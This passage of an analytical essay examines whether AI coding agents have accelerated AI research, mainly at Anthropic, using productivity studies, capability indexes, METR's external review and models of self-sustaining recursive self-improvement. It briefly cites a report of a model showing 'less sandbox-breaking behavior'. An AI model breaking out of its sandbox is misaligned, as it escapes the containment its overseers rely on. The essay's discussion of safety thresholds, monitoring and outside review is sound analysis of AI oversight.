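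Individual reports can also leave out the extra work created for colleagues. A developer who submits twice as many pull requests may truthfully report doubling their output, even if two reviewers spend an afternoon reviewing the extra code. Extra output also has diminishing returns. A team that could once build only its ten best features can now build its 30 best, but each of the additional 20 is worth less than any of the first ten.

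Measures of output can also understate gains by leaving out work that nobody would have done without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would otherwise have done it, so counting it as four years of saved labor overstates the gain, but it should still count for something if customers benefited from the fixes. Similar work would matter most for AI progress if it enabled an experiment that researchers had wanted to run for years but considered too laborious to code.

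Code counts also miss useful work that produces little code. When Claude found the debugging setting that was crashing training jobs at Anthropic, the fix may have required only a line or two. Comparisons between colleagues can understate AI's effect too, because a tool that someone builds with AI for the whole company also raises the output of people who don't use AI, which shrinks the measured difference. METR notes that surveys of individuals leave out research that agents do on their own and changes in how a company organizes its work.

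### From software firms to AI laboratories

The small rise in releases probably understates the gains for research code, which largely avoids the human steps that slow ordinary software. A researcher may write a script, run it once and delete it, without a colleague's review, a packaged release or any outside users.

Code for training and serving large models is closer to ordinary software, because many people depend on it. At Anthropic, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, human review of this code has become a bottleneck as the amount of code has grown. Anthropic now also has Claude check proposed changes. In a retrospective test, that check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's claude.ai website, which suggests that human reviewers can't yet leave the job entirely to Claude.

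AI laboratories also have advantages as users of coding agents. At the company in the pull-request study, AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Much of a frontier laboratory's code is presumably recent. Its staff can also use new models before anyone else. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. They attribute this more to the better model than to practice, but He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

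But the average GitHub developer is a poor proxy for an engineer at a frontier company. The quarter of developers who were most active before adopting AI gained much less than the rest. Adding the effects of the three generations of tools gives 1.9 times as many commits for this group, compared with 2.8 times for all developers. He et al. regard their results as an upper bound for ordinary firms, because the company they studied was enthusiastic about AI and placed no limit on spending.

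A gain of 1.5 to 2 times therefore seems more plausible than 4 or 8 for engineering at a frontier laboratory in early 2026. The lower range fits METR's value questions, the main pull-request estimate and Greenblatt's guess. None of these directly measures a laboratory's research engineering, and none covers models released after spring 2026. By Greenblatt's 2025 formula, speeding up engineering by 1.5 to 2 times would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.1 to 1.2 times.

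Unlike ordinary software, a laboratory's code also has to be tested in experiments that need chips, and someone has to decide whether to believe the results. The closest equivalent of a software release would be a new method that a laboratory adopts for its next large training run. Counting such methods per researcher, before and after coding agents arrived, would show how much of the extra code becomes progress, but no frontier company publishes that count.

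## Whether the pace of AI progress has changed

Without a count of adopted methods, the best evidence on pace is how quickly the models improve. Under Greenblatt's 2026 formula, overall progress should be about 1.18 times as fast if his April guess about Anthropic's staff was right, and about 1.75 times as fast if the fourfold gain the staff reported was real.

### What the measures could detect

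The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. It can serve as a rough speedometer because scores rise steadily each time training compute or algorithmic efficiency grows by a given factor. Cunningham and colleagues put the slope at about 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold increase. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods become three times as efficient, the index should rise by

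6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 17 points a year,

which is close to the observed rate.

| Labor acceleration | Overall progress | Index points a year | Extra points after six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 1.55 times | 1.18 times | 18 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 1.75 times | 26 | 5.6 |

Individual models deviate from the trend by about as much as the amounts in the last column. Anthropic computes its own version of the index, called AECI, partly from internal benchmarks. In April 2026 it drew a trend line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, while Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 above it. Someone who looked only at Mythos Preview could have concluded that progress had been 1.75 times as fast for half a year. With this much variation between models, a speedup of 1.18 times would take years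 to show up.

A bigger training run can also look like faster research. If a point means about the same on both indexes, a model trained with 2.4 times the compute the trend predicts would score 5.8 points above the trend line without any improvement in methods.

Pauses in training slow progress. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. At 15 points a year, a six-week pause means about 1.7 points less progress, more than half of what a 1.18-fold speed-up would add in a year. Companies have also become more willing to hold back finished models, so public scores may lag further behind what they have built.

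### Released models

Progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures: its index, METR's time horizon, and a combined score for mathematics. Two straight lines fitted these measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

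A new kind of model can roughly double the pace of AI progress without AI doing much of the research, so a later acceleration would not by itself show that AI was doing much of the research.

Released models show no clear sign of another break since then. Epoch's fitted trend is about 14 points a year, and the gain from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was equivalent to about 16 points a year. If progress had been 1.75 times as fast from April 2026, the gain between those two models should have been about 21 points instead of 17. One unusual model could explain a gap that small, but the result fits the lower prediction better. METR's time horizon can't settle the question, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

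Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the evidence in spring 2026. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's index, although Anthropic's own index made this less clear. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

The next models brought large gains on some tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares Claude Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, which came out around ten weeks earlier. Scores rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode, a coding test, but only from 83.5% to 89.3% on a test of computer use. These percentages can't be converted into a rate of progress, since some tests are close to their maximum and others are not. The comparison with Fable 5.1 also makes the gains look larger, because Claude Opus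 5.5 had already beaten that model on most of the same tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that METR was among the outside groups that tested the new model before release.

### Amodei and Naam

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that progress has become "drastically faster". The writer Ramez Naam looked at data from the same laboratories in September 2026 and asked where the intelligence explosion was. On his reading, OpenAI's models had made no clear gains on tests built from the company's real research tasks. He had also tried to place Mythos Preview on Epoch's public scale, with help from a Claude model, and found a smaller jump than Anthropic had. This second check is weak because its score for at least one older model didn't match Epoch's.

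Flat results on research tasks are compatible with rising general scores, because an average over many benchmarks can rise quickly while scores on the hardest engineering tasks barely change. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models usually beat people on optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. If the hardest engineering tasks slow research down, Naam's measure is more relevant to the future pace than the average is. But Naam had no access to unreleased models, which turned out to be the main evidence for Amodei's view.

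### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and internal monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. For most of 2026, Anthropic said it hadn't reached this point.

In an outside review, METR (2026) found that the argument in the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report was inadequately supported. Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence.

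In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the threshold and was about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5. It reached the same overall conclusion in its August risk report. Its September 1 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the acceleration of its research as in line with current trends. The estimates rose three weeks later, when the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

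The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to the company. Like the share of code that AI writes, this figure doesn't measure speed, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year, but two readings six months apart are weak evidence for any particular growth curve.

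### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a much more detailed investigation on November 5, 2026. Over 11 weeks, it had examined scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff members.

It found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz quotes METR's overall judgment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. That judgment applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

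In April, the estimated acceleration depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the bend in the trend. Growth rose 1.86-fold with the bend at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold with it at Opus 4.6. Both figures rested largely on Mythos Preview, which could have been a fluke. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. These models make a one-time jump much less plausible, and the new estimate is close to the lower April figure.

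METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports its estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR gave less weight to hiring, new data or a research breakthrough because these might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted.

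The timing still doesn't fit this explanation well. The trend bends in October 2025, when Anthropic's coding agents were much weaker than a year later, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role at first. If the pace has stayed near 1.9 times while AI's contribution grew, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate. That could have happened, or the pace may have kept rising and a single straight line hides it. The public evidence doesn't show which is true, and reasoning models had already produced one acceleration that owed little to AI systems doing research.

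METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is a reason to trust its judgment. METR had also been willing to criticize Anthropic's earlier risk report.

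### From the pace back to the staff

Greenblatt's formula, applied in reverse, gives the increase in the speed of staff labor that METR's figures would require. If overall progress is 1.9 or 2 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on whether its effect adds to the other causes or multiplies them. That would require staff labor to be three to four times as fast. At METR's low figure of 1.3, labor would need to be only about 1.7 times as fast, close to Greenblatt's guess in April.

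Staff using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If the calculation is right, the true gain is around a third of what they report. In April, Anthropic estimated that its pace would double when staff reported being about 40 times as productive. Its pace seems to have come close to doubling when they reported 12 times, so the estimate was probably too pessimistic about the value of labor.

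Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold of two years of progress in one also depends on how much of the acceleration is counted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said after reading the report and Anthropic's policy that the company seemed to have crossed it already. It has roughly done so if the whole acceleration counts. The threshold's wording suggests counting only the part due to AI, which is 1.6 to 1.8 and so somewhat short, though the uncertainty extends well above 2.

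METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithms that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is evidence against the strongest version of the compute argument, that extra labor is useless without extra experiments. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing throughout, so we can't tell from its experience what would happen if experiment compute stayed fixed. METR also changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Most of the gain so far has come from AI assisting people. CNA reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

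### When acceleration would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues derive their 15% threshold, above which progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips, from three quantities. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three exceeds 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of methods on capability.

The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for a given growth in research effort. "How Much Faster AI Would Progress If Research Engineering Were Free" estimates that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. The index gains 6.5 points for each 2.72-fold improvement in methods. For the three quantities to multiply to more than 1, one extra index point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Methods then eventually become about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly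 another point to the index, and the cycle repeats.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Under this model, Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

To see how close the company was, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. The two models are 16 points apart. Studies from early 2025 didn't clearly show any benefit from AI, so they assumed no gain at the start and used the fourfold gain from the Mythos Preview survey for the end. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. They consider even that too high, because staff probably overstated their gains and labor is only one input to research.

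The feedback can be large even below the threshold. At 9%, each index point eventually brings another 0.56 of a point, which brings another 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3. If staff and chips keep growing as before, progress would eventually run 2.3 times as fast as it would without AI's help. The table repeats the calculation with smaller gains, using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 to convert labor into research productivity.

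| Assumed gain over 16 points | Research productivity per point | Further points brought by each point | Eventual pace if inputs keep growing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labor 1.55 times as fast | 1.5% | 0.10 | 1.1 times |
| Labor 4 times as fast | 4.9% | 0.31 | 1.4 times |
| Research 4 times as productive | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times |

A doubling at Anthropic is therefore consistent with a loop that would still die down if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

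The threshold itself is uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year (the 2026 estimate for the whole development process) instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, below the 9% estimate. Two other corrections would raise the threshold. Coding agents now use a rapidly growing amount of compute, so research effort may be growing faster than threefold, in which case each unit of effort achieves less. And if many new methods work well only at large scale, better methods add less capability when training compute stays fixed.

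Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and a 16-point average includes early models that helped very little. The latest staff reports fit this expectation. To meet the 15% threshold, research productivity would have to double within about 4.5 index points, which Anthropic's models now gain in around two months. Reported productivity took a few months to double, so the company was probably still below the threshold, though perhaps not by much. Using reported labor productivity also overstates the loop's strength.

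Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be narrow. It needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, and benchmarks capture these better than they capture judgment or the ability to learn in unfamiliar settings. METR tests only well-specified tasks, so its results could also reflect narrow progress.

### Forecasts from 2025

Greenblatt's September 2025 projection began at 1.05 times the unassisted pace and reached about 1.15 in January 2027, which implies about 1.12 for October 2026. Even METR's low figure of 1.3 is about 1.24 after removing the part due to other causes, so the projection was probably too slow.

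Part of the error was about when capable models would arrive. Greenblatt expected AIs that could handle eight-hour engineering tasks inside a laboratory around January 2027, and he treated a 16-hour time horizon on METR's tasks as the sign that they had arrived. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview in spring 2026, most of a year earlier than he expected. He had also given a 15% chance to a speed-up of more than twofold, and METR's central estimate is close to that.

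The other forecast comes from a panel that METR assembled in 2025. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a threefold acceleration as fitting the previous three years of improvement, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, into every year. The median expert gave this a 20% chance of happening by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave it 8%.

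It is too early to grade the panel's forecasts, but Anthropic may be closer to a threefold increase in pace than a doubling suggests. The panel's three-year baseline includes the slower progress before April 2024, whereas METR's begins in March 2024. If the index rose by 8 points a year before the 2024 change and 15 afterward, the panel's baseline averages about 11. Anthropic's current pace of about 28 would be roughly 2.6 times that, with more than two years left in the forecast period. Although this is one company's pace on its own benchmarks, and models released across the industry still show a much smaller change, the 8% forecast now looks low.
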